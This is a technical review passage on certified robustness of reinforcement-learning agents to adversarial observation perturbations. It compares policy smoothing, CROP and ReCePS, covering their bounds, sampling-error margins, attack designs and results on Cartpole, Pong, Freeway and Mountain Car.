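Although the formula handles each threshold separately, no formula that uses only the clean distribution of rewards, B and σ can guarantee a higher average. The worst attack for one threshold need not be the worst for another, but in some games a single attack is the worst for all of them. One example is a one-step game that pays 200 if the first coordinate of the agent's noise is below 1.28σ, 100 if it is between 1.28σ and 2.33σ, and nothing if it is higher. Pushing this coordinate up by B lowers the probabilities of earning at least 100 and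 at least 200 to exactly the values in the formula. Kumar and colleagues (2020) use the same kind of stepped reward to show that their bound is tight.

The bound falls steadily as B grows, so a binary search can find the largest budget at which the average stays above a required level. The agent in the example keeps an average of at least 100 up to B = 1.80σ.

The certified mean doesn't show how much reward varies between episodes. At B/σ = 1 it is 152, but the agent still scores the full 200 in at least 61% of episodes, so its median reward stays at 200. In the worst case, it scores nothing in about 9% of episodes. Someone who cares mainly about disasters can apply Theorem 1 directly to the event they fear rather than rely on the mean.

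### The cost of estimating from a sample

The margin in step 3 can come from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. With confidence 1 − α, the measured share of episodes is within

√( ln(2/α) / 2m )

of the true probability for every threshold at once. For 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, this is 0.0136.

The margin reduces the certified reward more as the attacker's budget grows. In the example, it lowers 0.99 to 0.976 and 0.9 to 0.886, which reduces the certified reward by 3 points when there is no attack and by 10 points at B/σ = 1. The loss grows because Φ⁻¹ is very steep near 1. The drop from 0.99 to 0.976 moves the boundary of the worst-case region from 2.33 to 1.98 standard deviations from the centre, so the attacker starts about a third of a standard deviation closer to it.

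A margin of the same width everywhere is also too cautious for very likely events. If an agent succeeds in 9,900 of 10,000 episodes, its true success rate is almost certainly well above the lower bound of 0.976 that such a margin gives. The Clopper–Pearson method instead uses the count to find the lowest success rate at which so many successes would still be reasonably likely. Cohen and colleagues use it to bound the top label's share of the vote, as *Robust and Accurate* (2022) describes. Each Clopper–Pearson bound covers only one threshold, so a certificate with many thresholds must divide its 5% risk of error among them.

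In the Cartpole task, the agent earns one point for every step that it keeps a pole upright, up to 200, so its expected reward is the sum of the 200 probabilities of surviving to each step. Kumar and colleagues used the Clopper–Pearson method to bound each probability with 99.975% confidence, which makes all 200 bounds hold together with 95% confidence. For a measured survival rate of 0.99, this gives a lower bound of about 0.986, compared with 0.976 from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. The DKW bound is slightly better near 0.5, but Clopper–Pearson gave slightly better certificates for this task overall.

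The choice between DKW and Clopper–Pearson matters most when the agent never fails in the test. After 10,000 successes in a row, DKW guarantees a clean success rate of at least 0.986, while Clopper–Pearson, applied to this one event with 95% confidence, guarantees at least 0.9997. Under an attack with B/σ = 3, the guaranteed success rate is 21% with DKW and 67% with Clopper–Pearson.

### Four test tasks

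Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on two simple control problems and two Atari games. In Mountain Car, a car too weak to drive straight out of a valley has to rock back and forth to gain speed. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores a point for each crossing. The last column of the table is calculated from the time they report for a single episode on one graphics card.

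| Task | New observation at each step | Actions | Total reward | Time for 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 4 numbers describing the motion | discrete | steps survived, up to 200 | about half an hour |
| One-round Pong | 84 × 84 pixels | discrete | 1 if the agent scores, otherwise 0 | about an hour |
| Freeway (hard mode) | 84 × 84 pixels | discrete | crossings in 250 steps | just under 4 hours |
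| Mountain Car | position and speed | continuous | 1 if the car arrives within 999 steps, otherwise 0 | about 2 hours |

The experiments used a DQN for each of the first three tasks and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) for Mountain Car. DDPG trains one network to choose the action, here the car's acceleration, and another to estimate its Q-value. The reward theorem does not require discrete actions, because it concerns only whether an event has happened by the end of the episode. In Mountain Car that event is the car reaching the top, and the guarantee is the same even if the attack slightly changes the acceleration at every step.

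In one-round Pong and Mountain Car, the total reward is either 0 or 1, so the mean reward equals the probability of success. One application of Theorem 1 is therefore enough to compute the certificate.

The original Atari games are deterministic, so an agent could memorise a winning sequence of moves and ignore the screen, which would make any attack on its observations harmless. Kumar and colleagues therefore used versions that add some randomness to the agent's actions. Training on Freeway was unstable, so at each noise scale they trained five agents and kept the one that did best in validation runs.

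Each agent bases its decisions on several recent frames, four in the Atari games and five in the main versions of the control problems. The rule that the attack and the noise each change a frame only once reflects the assumption that an attacker can tamper with the agent's sensors but not its memory, and it also makes the guarantee stronger. If an Atari agent drew fresh noise for all four frames at every step, it would see each perturbed frame four times, each time with independent noise. The perturbation would then count four times towards the sum of squares, and the guarantee would have to allow for a budget of 2B.

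### Attacks on ordinary agents

To judge whether the certificates were useful, Kumar and colleagues needed to know how well an agent without noise would perform against an attacker with the same budget, so they designed an attack that saves its budget for important moments.

At each step, the attacker uses the agent's own network to estimate every action's Q-value from the true observation. It considers only actions whose Q-value is at least a set threshold below the best action's. In Pong, this should rule out attacks at most moments when the ball is far away. For each remaining action, the attacker changes the observation in small steps along the gradient until the agent would choose that action, then stops because further changes would waste budget. If it can force several of these actions, it picks the one with the lowest Q-value. If it can force none within its remaining budget, it leaves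 the observation unchanged and saves the budget for later steps.

An attacker with a high threshold waits for moments when a mistake is very harmful, while one with a low threshold strikes sooner and may run out of budget. Kumar and colleagues tried several thresholds and reported the most damaging one for each budget, averaging over 1,000 episodes. In Mountain Car, the attacker cannot work through a list of actions, so it looks for a perturbation that lowers the estimated value of the agent's acceleration, with a penalty on the perturbation's size. For this task they averaged over 250 episodes.

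The attacks worked well against ordinary agents. In one-round Pong and Cartpole, the ordinary agent's average score under attack was lower than the smoothed agent's certified average. Kumar and colleagues plot these results without stating the values, and they do not claim the same result for Freeway or Mountain Car.

The smoothed agent's certified bound can be fairly compared with the ordinary agent's score under attack. The ordinary agent's worst-case score is at most the score measured in the test, since a stronger attack could only lower it. The certificate is a lower bound on the smoothed agent's average score under any attack within the same budget. If that bound is higher than the ordinary agent's measured score, the smoothed agent has the better worst case, apart from sampling error.

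The ordinary agent is a weak baseline, though. It had no protection against attacks, and Kumar and colleagues did not compare their agents with an adversarially trained one. In Cartpole, they also tested a version that sees only the latest frame, which is enough to play the game because its four numbers describe the complete state. Without noise, the five-frame agent was much more vulnerable to attack than the one-frame agent. They suggest this is because its Q-network is more complicated, with 20 inputs instead of 4. Part of the smoothed agent's lead in the main Cartpole test may therefore exist because five frames were a poor design choice for the ordinary agent. Smoothing still did better in the one-frame version, but only for large perturbations.

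Wang and colleagues remark that the certified reward quickly drops to zero as the budget grows, and that even at small budgets it is well below what the same agent earns without noise. In *ReCePS*, Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) report tighter bounds than this certificate on Cartpole and Freeway. The improvement would have to come from better handling of the sampling error, since the formula itself is already tight.

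### Why the smoothed agents seemed so robust

Kumar and colleagues also attacked the smoothed agents, replacing each Q-value in the earlier attack with its average over 128 random noise vectors, a technique borrowed from attacks on smoothed classifiers. The smoothed agents scored far better under this attack than their certificates guarantee.

Either the certificates greatly understate the agent's robustness, or the attack was weak. Kumar and colleagues say they cannot tell which, but they give one reason to suspect the attack. A smoothed classifier combines its results for many noisy copies of an input, so an attacker who changes the combined result changes the decision. An agent under policy smoothing acts on a single noisy observation. Even if the attacker makes a bad action look best on average, the noise the agent actually draws may still lead it to the right action, in which case the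 attacker has used part of its budget without effect.

The rules of the attack suggest a second weakness. It uses its budget only when it can change which action looks best on average, but a perturbation could do harm without changing that. Suppose the noise causes the agent to make a mistake 1% of the time at a critical moment. By the formula of Theorem 1, a perturbation of norm σ might raise this to as much as 9%. If the right action still looked best on average, the attack would leave the picture unchanged. A better attacker would look for perturbations that raise the chance of a mistake at the moments that matter most.

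For a given budget, the smoothed agent's true worst-case average reward lies between the certified value and its score under the best known attack. If that attack is weak, the range is wide. The certified value is still a valid lower bound, but the score under attack is poor evidence of how the agent would do against a determined attacker.

### What went wrong in the full game of Pong

One round of Pong lasts about 100 steps. In a full game, which continues until one side has 21 points, the certificates were useless because the smoothed agent's guaranteed score was no longer above the ordinary agent's score under attack.

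Kumar and colleagues attribute the looseness of the guarantee to the theorem's worst case, which ignores how weakly the rounds are linked. Only the positions of the paddles and the momentum of the ball carry over between rounds, so an attacker who spoils one round has to attack again to spoil the next.

Repeating the same attack in each of n rounds takes √n times the budget of a single round, or 4.6 times for 21 rounds. To keep B/σ the same, the designer would have to make the noise 4.6 times stronger, but a longer game doesn't make the agent any better at detecting the ball through noise.

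A simplified game shows how much of the guarantee can be lost. The game has exactly 21 independent rounds, and the reward is the number of rounds won. The smoothed agent wins each round with probability 0.99, so it wins 20.8 rounds on average without an attack. An attacker uses a perturbation of norm 0.5σ in every round, for a total norm of 2.29σ over the game. The table gives the number of wins that each calculation method can guarantee.

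| Method | Guaranteed average wins out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Theorem 1 for each round separately, exact probabilities | 20.3 |
| Theorem 1 for the whole game, exact probabilities | 19.2 |
| Whole game, 10,000 episodes, Clopper–Pearson | about 16 |
| Whole game, 10,000 episodes, DKW | 9.3 |

Going from separate rounds to the whole game raises the possible loss from 0.5 rounds to 1.6. But most of the drop in the guarantee in this example comes from sampling, which Kumar and colleagues do not mention in their explanation. The agent is practically certain to win at least 10 of the 21 rounds, but after 10,000 episodes the DKW margin limits the lower bound on this probability to 0.986. A shift of 2.29 standard deviations then reduces the bound to 0.47. The same happens at every other threshold, including winning at least one round.

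Kumar and colleagues used the DKW inequality for the full game, so this probably contributed to their result as well. Playing more episodes would narrow the margin only slowly, because a margin one tenth as wide takes 100 times as many episodes. At their reported speed of about four seconds per game, a million games would take more than six weeks on one graphics card.

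## Can each single action be guaranteed as well as the total reward?

A guarantee on the total reward does not show what the agent will do at any particular moment. *CROP* uses Gaussian noise to certify single actions as well as total rewards. Wu and colleagues posted it in June 2021, a few days before Kumar and colleagues released their paper.

Under policy smoothing, the agent acts on a single noisy copy of each observation. To certify an action, Wu and colleagues use averaged smoothing, in which the agent runs the network on thousands of noisy copies and acts on the average of the outputs.

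### A certified radius for an action

Wu and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, certify that a discrete action stays exactly the same. This guarantee would rarely hold for a continuous action.

*CROP* changes how a DQN chooses its actions. At each step, the agent makes m copies of the observation, adds independent Gaussian noise to each and runs them all through the Q-network. It clips every Q-value to a fixed range, from V_min to V_max, averages the clipped values for each action and takes the action with the highest average. For networks that output action probabilities instead of Q-values, Wu and colleagues suggest averaging the probabilities.

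To find the certified radius, we first rescale the averages so that V_min becomes 0 and V_max becomes 1. Let q₁ and q₂ be the rescaled averages of the best and second-best actions. The classifier theorem has a version for averaged scores, under which a perturbation v changes Φ⁻¹ of each average by at most ‖v‖/σ. The attacker can therefore lower Φ⁻¹(q₁) by ‖v‖/σ at most and raise Φ⁻¹(q₂) by the same amount. The second action cannot catch up with the first while 2‖v‖/σ is smaller than the gap between them, so the agent's choice is safe for every perturbation with a norm below

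r = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)).

Every other action has a lower Q-value and needs an even larger perturbation to be chosen. The formula is the same as for a smoothed classifier, with rescaled Q-values in place of vote shares.

Suppose the two averages are 0.7 and 0.5 and σ is 0.1. If Q-values can range from 0 to 1, the radius is 0.05 × (0.524 − 0), or about 0.026. If they can range from −1 to 2, the rescaled averages are 0.567 and 0.5, and the radius is about 0.008. The gap between the actions is the same in both cases, but a wider range lets the Q-values on some noisy copies be more extreme, and the guarantee has to cover the worst case. For averages near the middle of the range, the radius is roughly 1.25σ times the gap between the two actions, divided by the width of the range.

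The network has no fixed output range, so Wu and colleagues estimate one by playing some episodes and recording the Q-values. A poor estimate cannot invalidate the certificate, because the agent clips its values to the chosen range. But a range that is too narrow can make the agent play worse. With V_max set to 0.5 in the example, an agent that valued the two actions at 0.7 and 0.5 on every copy would clip both to 0.5 and could no longer tell them apart.

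Averaging also discards information about how consistently the network ranks the actions. In the same example, the first action ranks first on every noisy copy. If the agent chose by majority vote, as a smoothed classifier does, 10,000 unanimous copies would certify a radius of about 0.34 with 95% confidence, 13 times the radius from the averages. Q-values are especially prone to this problem because one move in a long game often changes the expected total reward only slightly, even when the network ranks the moves consistently.

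### The cost of averaging at every step

The agent can only estimate the averages. Wu and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average of bounded values is likely to stray from the true average. With confidence 1 − α in each direction, the error is at most

(V_max − V_min) · √( ln(1/α) / 2m ).

For 10,000 copies and 95% confidence, the margin is 1.2% of the value range. The method subtracts this margin from the best action's average and adds it to the runner-up's. In the example, this reduces the radius from 0.026 to 0.023 with the narrow range, and from 0.008 to 0.005 with the wide one. If the two averages differ by less than 2.4% of the range, the action gets no certificate. With 100 copies, they must differ by at least 24% of the range.

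On the graphics cards used in the experiments, 10,000 passes through the network took between 2 and 9 seconds. The agent needs that many passes at every step, so an episode of 500 steps takes between 17 and 75 minutes, even when nothing is being certified. An agent under policy smoothing needs one pass per step.

Averaged smoothing has the advantage that it can provide a certificate while the agent is in use. The agent sees only the perturbed observation, but it can calculate a certified radius around it. If the attack is smaller than this radius, the clean observation lies within the radius, so the agent has chosen the same action it would have chosen without the attack. The episode certificate of Kumar and colleagues is calculated from test games and cannot be used to identify when a particular decision is unsafe.

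The radius strictly applies only to an agent that knows the exact averages. The agent in *CROP* estimates them from samples and always takes the action with the highest estimate. Cohen and colleagues' classifier can abstain when its sample doesn't show a clear winner, but an agent playing a game has to act. An attack just inside the radius could make the exact averages almost equal, and sampling error could then determine which action the agent takes. A cautious user would assume a radius slightly smaller than the stated one.

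### Three ways to bound the total reward

*CROP* also contains three lower bounds on the total reward, all of which assume that each perturbation stays within a per-step budget b. Two use the single-draw agent of policy smoothing and treat the whole episode as one noisy input. The third uses the averaged agent and is computed by working through every game that an attack could cause.

| | Expectation bound | Percentile bound | Tree search |
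|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | one draw per step | one draw per step | average over many copies |
| What it bounds | mean total reward | a chosen percentile, such as the median | every run from one starting state |
| Game may be random | yes | yes | no |
| Original proof allows an adaptive adversary | no | no | yes |
| Time to certify | usually under 3 hours | usually under 3 hours | a few hours to 5 days |

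The first two bounds require a limit on the attack's combined norm across all steps. A per-step budget of b allows a combined norm of up to b√H over H steps, so a budget of 0.01 allows up to 0.22 over 500 steps.

A guarantee for the episode budget B = b√H therefore covers every attacker with the per-step budget b. It may be stricter than necessary, because it also covers attackers who put all of B into one step, which the per-step budget forbids. Conversely, no single perturbation can exceed the episode budget, so a guarantee for a per-step budget of b covers every attacker with an episode budget of b. That guarantee also covers total perturbations far larger than such an attacker can make.

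### Smoothing the whole episode

The expectation bound starts from the agent's mean total reward in noisy episodes without an attack. The mean is a smooth function of the perturbations, and Wu and colleagues prove that an attack can lower it by at most

(J_max − J_min) · √(2/π) · b√H/σ,

where J_min and J_max are the lowest and highest total rewards that the rules of the game allow. Since √(2/π) is about 0.8, the bound becomes useless once b√H reaches 1.25σ, even for an agent with a perfect score. For 500 steps, that happens at b = 0.056σ.

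Wu and colleagues call their bound too loose for practical use. It is loose partly because the proof measures each reward from the bottom of the range. Measuring from the middle would halve the constant in the bound. For the agent in the earlier example, which scores 0, 100 or 200 and averages 189, their formula guarantees a mean of 29 when the combined norm equals σ. The method of Kumar and colleagues guarantees 152, before allowing for sampling error.

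The percentile bound is much better and does not require J_min or J_max. Pick a percentile to protect, written as a fraction p, and calculate

p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − b√H/σ).

The p-th percentile of the total reward under attack is at least the p′-th percentile without one. For the median, p is 0.5. If the combined norm is σ, p′ is 0.16, so the median score under attack is at least the score the agent exceeds in 84% of its clean episodes. If the combined norm is 2σ, the median is only guaranteed to be at least the 2.3rd percentile of the clean scores. For the agent in the example, the guaranteed median is at least 200 in the first case and 100 in the second.

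Rare percentiles are hard to estimate. With 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, even the worst observed score is a safe lower bound only for percentiles above about 0.03%. This limits the median certificate to a combined norm of 3.4σ, or a per-step budget of 0.15σ over 500 steps. On Pong, Wu and colleagues found that σ between 0.01 and 0.03 suited almost all of their agents, so the median certificate covers a per-step budget of at most about 0.005. Even the 0.001-per-pixel attack of Huang and colleagues requires a budget of 0.084 for each new frame.

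### Do these two bounds hold against an attacker who adapts?

The proofs of both bounds fix the whole sequence of perturbations before averaging over the noise. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes an adaptive adversary.

This excludes even a simple attacker who looks at the current frame and computes a harmful perturbation. Such an attacker is adaptive in the relevant sense because the current frame depends on the agent's earlier moves, which depend on the earlier noise. Wu and colleagues tested their bounds with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly adjusts the perturbation in the harmful direction while keeping it within the budget. PGD recomputes the perturbation at every step of the game, so their proofs do not strictly cover this attack.

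Theorem 1 of Kumar and colleagues closes the gap without changing the percentile bound at all. Let y be the agent's p′-th percentile in clean episodes, so that it scores at least y with probability 1 − p′. The bell curve is symmetric, which gives

Φ⁻¹(1 − p′) = −Φ⁻¹(p′) = −Φ⁻¹(p) + b√H/σ.

Applied to the event "the total reward is at least y" with an episode budget of B = b√H, Theorem 1 subtracts b√H/σ from the right-hand side, which leaves −Φ⁻¹(p). The agent therefore scores at least y with probability at least 1 − p under any attack, adaptive or not, which is the percentile bound.

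The expectation bound also holds against adaptive adversaries. If the total reward is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, its mean equals the probability that it exceeds a uniformly random threshold drawn from that range after the game. Theorem 1 applies to this probability because it covers events that depend partly on chance. Its bound falls by at most 0.4 per unit of B/σ, half the rate that Wu and colleagues allow for. Both sets of published numbers therefore hold against adaptive adversaries, although the original proofs do not establish this.

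### Searching every game the attacker could cause

The third bound is the most original part of *CROP*. Zhang and colleagues had judged it impractical to play out every game that an attack could cause, but Wu and colleagues did so by using certified radii to limit the number of games.

At any state, the agent's actions can be ranked by their average Q-values. The action ranked k + 1 has its own radius,

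r_k = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q_{k+1})),

below which an attacker cannot lift it above the top action. For averages of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, a value range from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.1, the radii are 0.026 for the second action and 0.052 for the third. An attacker with a per-step budget of 0.03 might be able to force the second action but certainly not the third, so the search follows two branches from this state instead of three.

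The search first plays the game without an attack. Suppose the agent scores 3 points and the smallest radius along the way is 0.02. For any budget below 0.02, no action can change, so 3 points are guaranteed. At 0.02, one action may change, so the search returns to that state, takes the other action and plays the new game to the end, computing radii as it goes. If the new game earns 2 points, the guarantee drops to 2. It stays there until the budget reaches the next smallest radius found in either game, when another branch opens. The search thus gives a guaranteed score for every budget, and this score falls in steps as the budget grows. A priority queue, a list that always yields its smallest item first, stores the unopened branches.

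Two shortcuts reduce the work. If the game never gives negative rewards, the search can abandon a branch as soon as its score reaches the lowest final score already found, because playing on cannot lower the minimum. The search also remembers states it has already visited. To make the first shortcut possible, Wu and colleagues changed the scoring so that losing a ball cost nothing. (They describe this as a change to Freeway, but only Pong has a ball.)

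This bound holds for every run, whereas the other two hold only on average or for a given share of runs. It also covers adaptive adversaries from the outset, because the tree includes the game that results from any action the attacker forces, whatever the reason for forcing it.

The assumptions are much stricter. The game must be deterministic, meaning the same action in the same state always has the same result, and the certificate covers only one starting state. The program must also be able to return to an earlier state and try a different action, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible outside one. In the worst case, the number of games still grows exponentially with the number of steps. The same team later reused the search in COPA, a defence against poisoned training data.

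The search relies on a separate estimate at every state, and each estimate could be wrong. Wu and colleagues put the overall confidence at (1 − α)^N, where N is the number of states at which the attacker could strike. Their certificate allows a perturbation at every step, though they expect N to be small because real attackers can usually perturb only a few. On the Atari games, they searched 200 steps with α = 0.05. If N = 200, the guaranteed confidence is only 0.0035%.

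Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, so the true confidence is probably much higher. The problem is also easy to fix by widening the margin. An overall confidence of 95% across 200 states needs a margin of 2.0% of the value range instead of 1.2%, and 10,000 states would need 2.5%.

### Nine agents under test

Kumar and colleagues trained their agents with the same noise they used for certification. Wu and colleagues mostly took existing methods for making agents robust and asked how well each could be certified. For four of the nine methods, they used trained networks released by the original researchers.

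| Method | How it differs from ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Standard DQN | no defence |
| Gaussian training | adds noise with σ = 0.005 to the training frames |
| Adversarial training | attacks half of the training frames |
| Zhang and colleagues, attack-based | penalises changes of action that an attack can find |
| Zhang and colleagues, bound-based | penalises changes of action that computed bounds cannot rule out |
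| RadialRL | minimises an upper bound on the training loss under attack |
| CARRL | trains normally, then picks the action with the highest guaranteed Q-value |
| NoisyNet | adds noise to the network's weights |
| GradDQN | trains under attack and optimises the worst results |

Wu and colleagues tested the first six on Pong and Freeway, and all nine on Cartpole and a driving simulation called Highway. In Highway, the agent receives a table with the positions and speeds of five vehicles, including its own. It can change lanes, speed up, slow down or carry on, and it gets more reward for driving fast in the right-hand lane without crashing. The radii are averages over 10 episodes.

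| Task | Steps for action radii, expectation and percentile bounds | Steps for the tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Pong and Freeway | 500 | 200 |
| Cartpole | 200 | 10 |
| Highway | 30 | 10 |

The search covered only the first 10 steps of Cartpole because the agent earns a point at every step, which makes it hard to abandon a branch early. That is a twentieth of a full episode. (The results site for *CROP* gives 30 steps for the Highway search.)

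On Freeway, RadialRL had the largest certified radii for σ up to 1.0, and the two methods of Zhang and colleagues also did well. RadialRL's radius reached 1.6 at σ = 1.0 and then declined, because more noise also brings the averages closer together. The radii for the methods of Zhang and colleagues kept growing up to σ = 4.0, where they exceeded 2.0. A change of 1/255 to every pixel of an 84 by 84 frame has a norm of 0.33. Standard, Gaussian and adversarial training gave small radii at every noise scale, and the agents' clean scores fell quickly as σ grew.

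The success at σ = 4.0 is a little suspicious. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so noise this large hides the picture in any single copy, yet these agents scored as well as they did without noise. They may have learned to move forward almost regardless of the traffic, which is a reasonable way to play because Freeway rewards only crossings. An agent that always pressed "up" would have an unlimited certified radius, so large radii and good scores are not enough to show that an agent sees well through noise.

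Pong is harder because the small noise scales that suit the game keep every radius small, even for the bound-based method of Zhang and colleagues, which did best there. With 10,000 copies and 95% confidence, the sampling margin limits the radius to 2.25σ, even if the best action has the highest possible value on every copy and the runner-up the lowest. At σ = 0.03 this is 0.07, too little to cover a change of 0.001 in every pixel of a frame. Zhang and colleagues had certified their bound-based Pong agent against changes about four times as large by analysing the network directly, so noise was the weaker way to certify actions for an agent trained specifically to be easy to analyse.

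Other methods did better on the low-dimensional tasks. CARRL did well on Cartpole as σ increased, and on Highway when σ was small. Wu and colleagues left it out of the Atari tests because its bounds become too loose for inputs as large as a screen. RadialRL had the best reward certificates on Highway under strong noise.

### When a Pong agent is easiest to mislead

The certified radius in Pong rises and falls in a regular cycle. Wu and colleagues show this over 160 frames, in which their agent wins two points of about 80 frames each. The radius is small when a new ball starts moving towards the opponent. It grows after the opponent returns the ball, and rises steeply as the ball approaches the agent's paddle. It drops sharply when the opponent misses and the ball leaves the screen.

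The agent is most vulnerable when its choice of action matters least, because the radius depends on the gap between the Q-values, which is the network's estimate of how much value a wrong move would lose. So if an attacker with per-step budget b can force an action, that action's average Q-value is below the best one by at most 0.8 · b/σ of the value range. With b = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the estimated loss from a forced move is at most 8% of the range. The network's estimate may be wrong, though, and an attacker who forces many slightly bad moves may do a lot of damage in total.

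The cycle supports Kumar and colleagues' case against requiring every action to stay the same. The smallest radius in the episode determines whether all the actions are safe, and in Pong it is likely to occur when the ball is nowhere near the agent. The tree search can tolerate a harmless change of action, but only after playing out the game that follows. Wu and colleagues suggest speeding up the search by skipping the steps in which the ball is flying between the paddles.

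### How close the attacks came to the bounds

Wu and colleagues checked their certificates by attacking the same agents with PGD at every step. No attack pushed the reward below a certified bound. The expectation bound was far below the rewards under attack, but the percentile bound was much closer.

For the tree search, the certified score and the score under attack were identical over a wide range of budgets. Where they match, the bound cannot be improved and no stronger attack exists, at least for that starting state. But some of these matches are easy to achieve, because both scores equal the clean score when the budget is too small to change any action. The scores on the Atari games were also small whole numbers. On Freeway, the guaranteed score over 200 steps was between 0 and 3 wherever Wu and colleagues give a value, and so few possible results make an exact match less surprising.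 The more informative matches are on Freeway at large budgets, where the certificates for both methods of Zhang and colleagues stayed close to the attacked scores. On Highway, a clear gap remained for RadialRL and CARRL at high noise, and either a better attack or a better bound could narrow it.

The guaranteed scores also show that the best σ depends on the expected attack. With a per-step budget of 0.001, the bound-based agent had a guaranteed score of 3 on Freeway at σ = 0.005, but only 1 at large σ. With a budget of 1.2, RadialRL had a guaranteed score of 2 at σ = 0.75, but only 1 at σ = 1.0. On Pong, the search guaranteed a score above zero only for small σ and small budgets.

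A budget of 1.2 per step is very large for policy smoothing. Over 200 steps it gives a combined norm of 17, or 23 times the noise scale of 0.75. At that noise scale, 10,000 episodes can certify the median only up to a per-step budget of 0.18. The tree search can certify larger budgets because it does not count perturbations that fail to change an action. Even if an attacker uses the full budget at all 200 steps, a perturbation that leaves the action unchanged has no effect on the next step. Theorem 1 uses no information about individual actions, so it has to count every perturbation towards the total.

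In several cases, two agents earned the same reward under attack but had very different certificates, as Zhang and colleagues had also found with their two Pong agents.

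## Do the guarantees extend to other attacks and to teams of agents?

Almost all of the guarantees so far protect a single agent and measure an attack by the ℓ2 norm of its changes to the observations. In *ReCePS*, Mu and colleagues try to certify the mean total reward against a wider range of attacks, including ones that replace the agent's actions. For attacks on observations, they keep policy smoothing unchanged and only calculate the bound differently.

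They argue that the expectation bound in *CROP* is loose, that Kumar and colleagues' method loses information about the reward by splitting it into thresholds, and that both of these earlier reward certificates handle only ℓ2 perturbations of observations.

### Measuring an attack by how much it changes the odds

An attack makes some episodes more likely and others less likely. Let r be the probability density of an episode under attack divided by its density without an attack. An *f-divergence* is the average of f(r) over episodes without an attack, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. It is zero if the attack changes nothing, and different choices of f give different measures of how much the attack changes the distribution of episodes.

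For ℓ2 attacks, Mu and colleagues use the hockey-stick divergence. For λ ≥ 1 its function is f(r) = max(r − λ, 0), so it counts only episodes that the attack makes more than λ times as likely. If this divergence is at most d, then for every event

probability under attack ≤ λ · (clean probability) + d.

This is the inequality of differential privacy, with λ in place of e^ε and d in place of δ. For Gaussian noise and an episode budget B, the value of d is

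Φ(B/2σ − (σ/B) ln λ) − λ · Φ(−B/2σ − (σ/B) ln λ).

With B = σ and λ = 3, d is about 0.11. An event that has a 1% probability without an attack therefore has at most a 14% probability under any attack with this budget.

The certificate is the lowest mean reward among all distributions of episodes whose divergence from the clean one is at most d. Some of these distributions correspond to no possible attack, so the result may be too low but never too high. Searching over all distributions directly would be hopeless, since there is one unknown for every possible episode. Convex duality reduces the search to two unknowns, c and w > 0:

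mean reward under attack ≥ max { c − w·d − w · E[f*((c − J)/w)] }.

Here J is the total reward of a clean episode with smoothing noise, and f*(y) is the largest value of xy − f(x) over all x ≥ 0. The expression in brackets is concave in c and w, so standard software finds the maximum quickly. *CRFL* (2021), which defends models trained across many devices, credits this approach to 2020 work on classifiers by Dvijotham and colleagues.

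The earlier example agent scores 0, 100 or 200 and averages 189, which is 11 points short of 200. With B = σ and λ = 3, the attack can at most triple this shortfall to 33 points and add another 22 points (0.11 × 200) through the term d. The certified mean is therefore 200 − 33 − 22 = 145.

Mu and colleagues play 1,000 noisy episodes to choose c and w. They then play 10,000 new episodes to estimate the expectation, and subtract a margin given by Hoeffding's inequality to get a lower bound that holds with 99% confidence.

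### Can it beat a bound that is already tight?

Mu and colleagues tested *ReCePS* on Cartpole, Freeway and Mountain Car, using some of Kumar and colleagues' training and attack code. They report that it certifies higher rewards than the threshold method as the budget grows, on both Cartpole (σ = 0.2 and 0.4) and Freeway (σ = 0.03 and 0.05). The improvement is largest on Freeway and shrinks at larger σ. They plot the certified rewards but don't give the values.

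They also report that the running time per budget fell from 0.039 seconds to 0.016 on Cartpole and was 0.03 seconds for both methods on Freeway. These times must exclude playing the episodes, which took Kumar and colleagues about half an hour for Cartpole, so the saving hardly matters.

The higher rewards are puzzling because, as explained earlier, no formula can guarantee more than the threshold method from the same information. Both methods bound the mean total reward, assume the same episode budget, and use only the clean rewards, B, and σ. The table compares the two methods for the example agent, assuming we know its clean probabilities exactly.

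| Certified mean reward | B/σ = 1 | B/σ = 2 | B/σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold method | 152 | 86 | 29 |
| Hockey-stick divergence, best λ | 145 | 69 | 25 |

The threshold method gives a tighter bound because it effectively uses the best λ for each threshold, while the hockey-stick bound has to use one λ for all of them. The thresholds also lose no information in these tasks, because Cartpole and Freeway have whole-number scores and there can be a threshold at every possible total.

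*ReCePS* has no advantage in sampling error either. For the same episodes and confidence, the DKW margin for the threshold method is the same size as Hoeffding's margin for the hockey-stick bound, and the threshold method always gives a bound at least as high. For the example agent, with 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, the threshold method guarantees 142 at B/σ = 1 and 71 at B/σ = 2, while the hockey-stick bound guarantees 137 and 61.

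Mu and colleagues offer a proof that their bound is at least as high as the threshold bound. They average over the thresholds, weighting each by the probability of reaching it, and assume the weights add up to 1. For the example agent, the weights are 1, 0.99 and 0.9, which add up to 2.89, so the proof fails.

The measured improvement may be an artefact of the optimisation. With the hockey-stick divergence, the formula is valid only if c − J is at most w in every possible episode, including those too rare to appear in the sample. Suppose a Cartpole agent survives all 200 steps in each of its 10,000 clean episodes. If the solver checks the condition only against those episodes, it can set c to 200 and shrink w towards zero, which falsely certifies a reward of 200 against an attack of any size. The algorithm in *ReCePS* gives the solver only sampled rewards, so this could have inflated the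 results, but it is unclear whether it did. Until that is known, the threshold method is the safer choice for ℓ2 attacks.

The claim that *ReCePS* covers adaptive adversaries is better supported. Mu and colleagues reuse the step where Kumar and colleagues move the whole budget to the first coordinate of the first perturbation. That argument limits how far any adaptive attack can raise the probability of any event, which is what the hockey-stick divergence measures. The value of d above is therefore also valid for adaptive attackers.

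The f-divergence method is more useful when the noise is too complicated for the Neyman–Pearson lemma. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) uses it for classifiers trained on tampered data, where the noise is a mixture of many random choices and the density ratio is hard to handle. A direct approach there would also need a new derivation by hand for every change to the noise or the threat model, whereas policy smoothing with Gaussian noise has neither problem.

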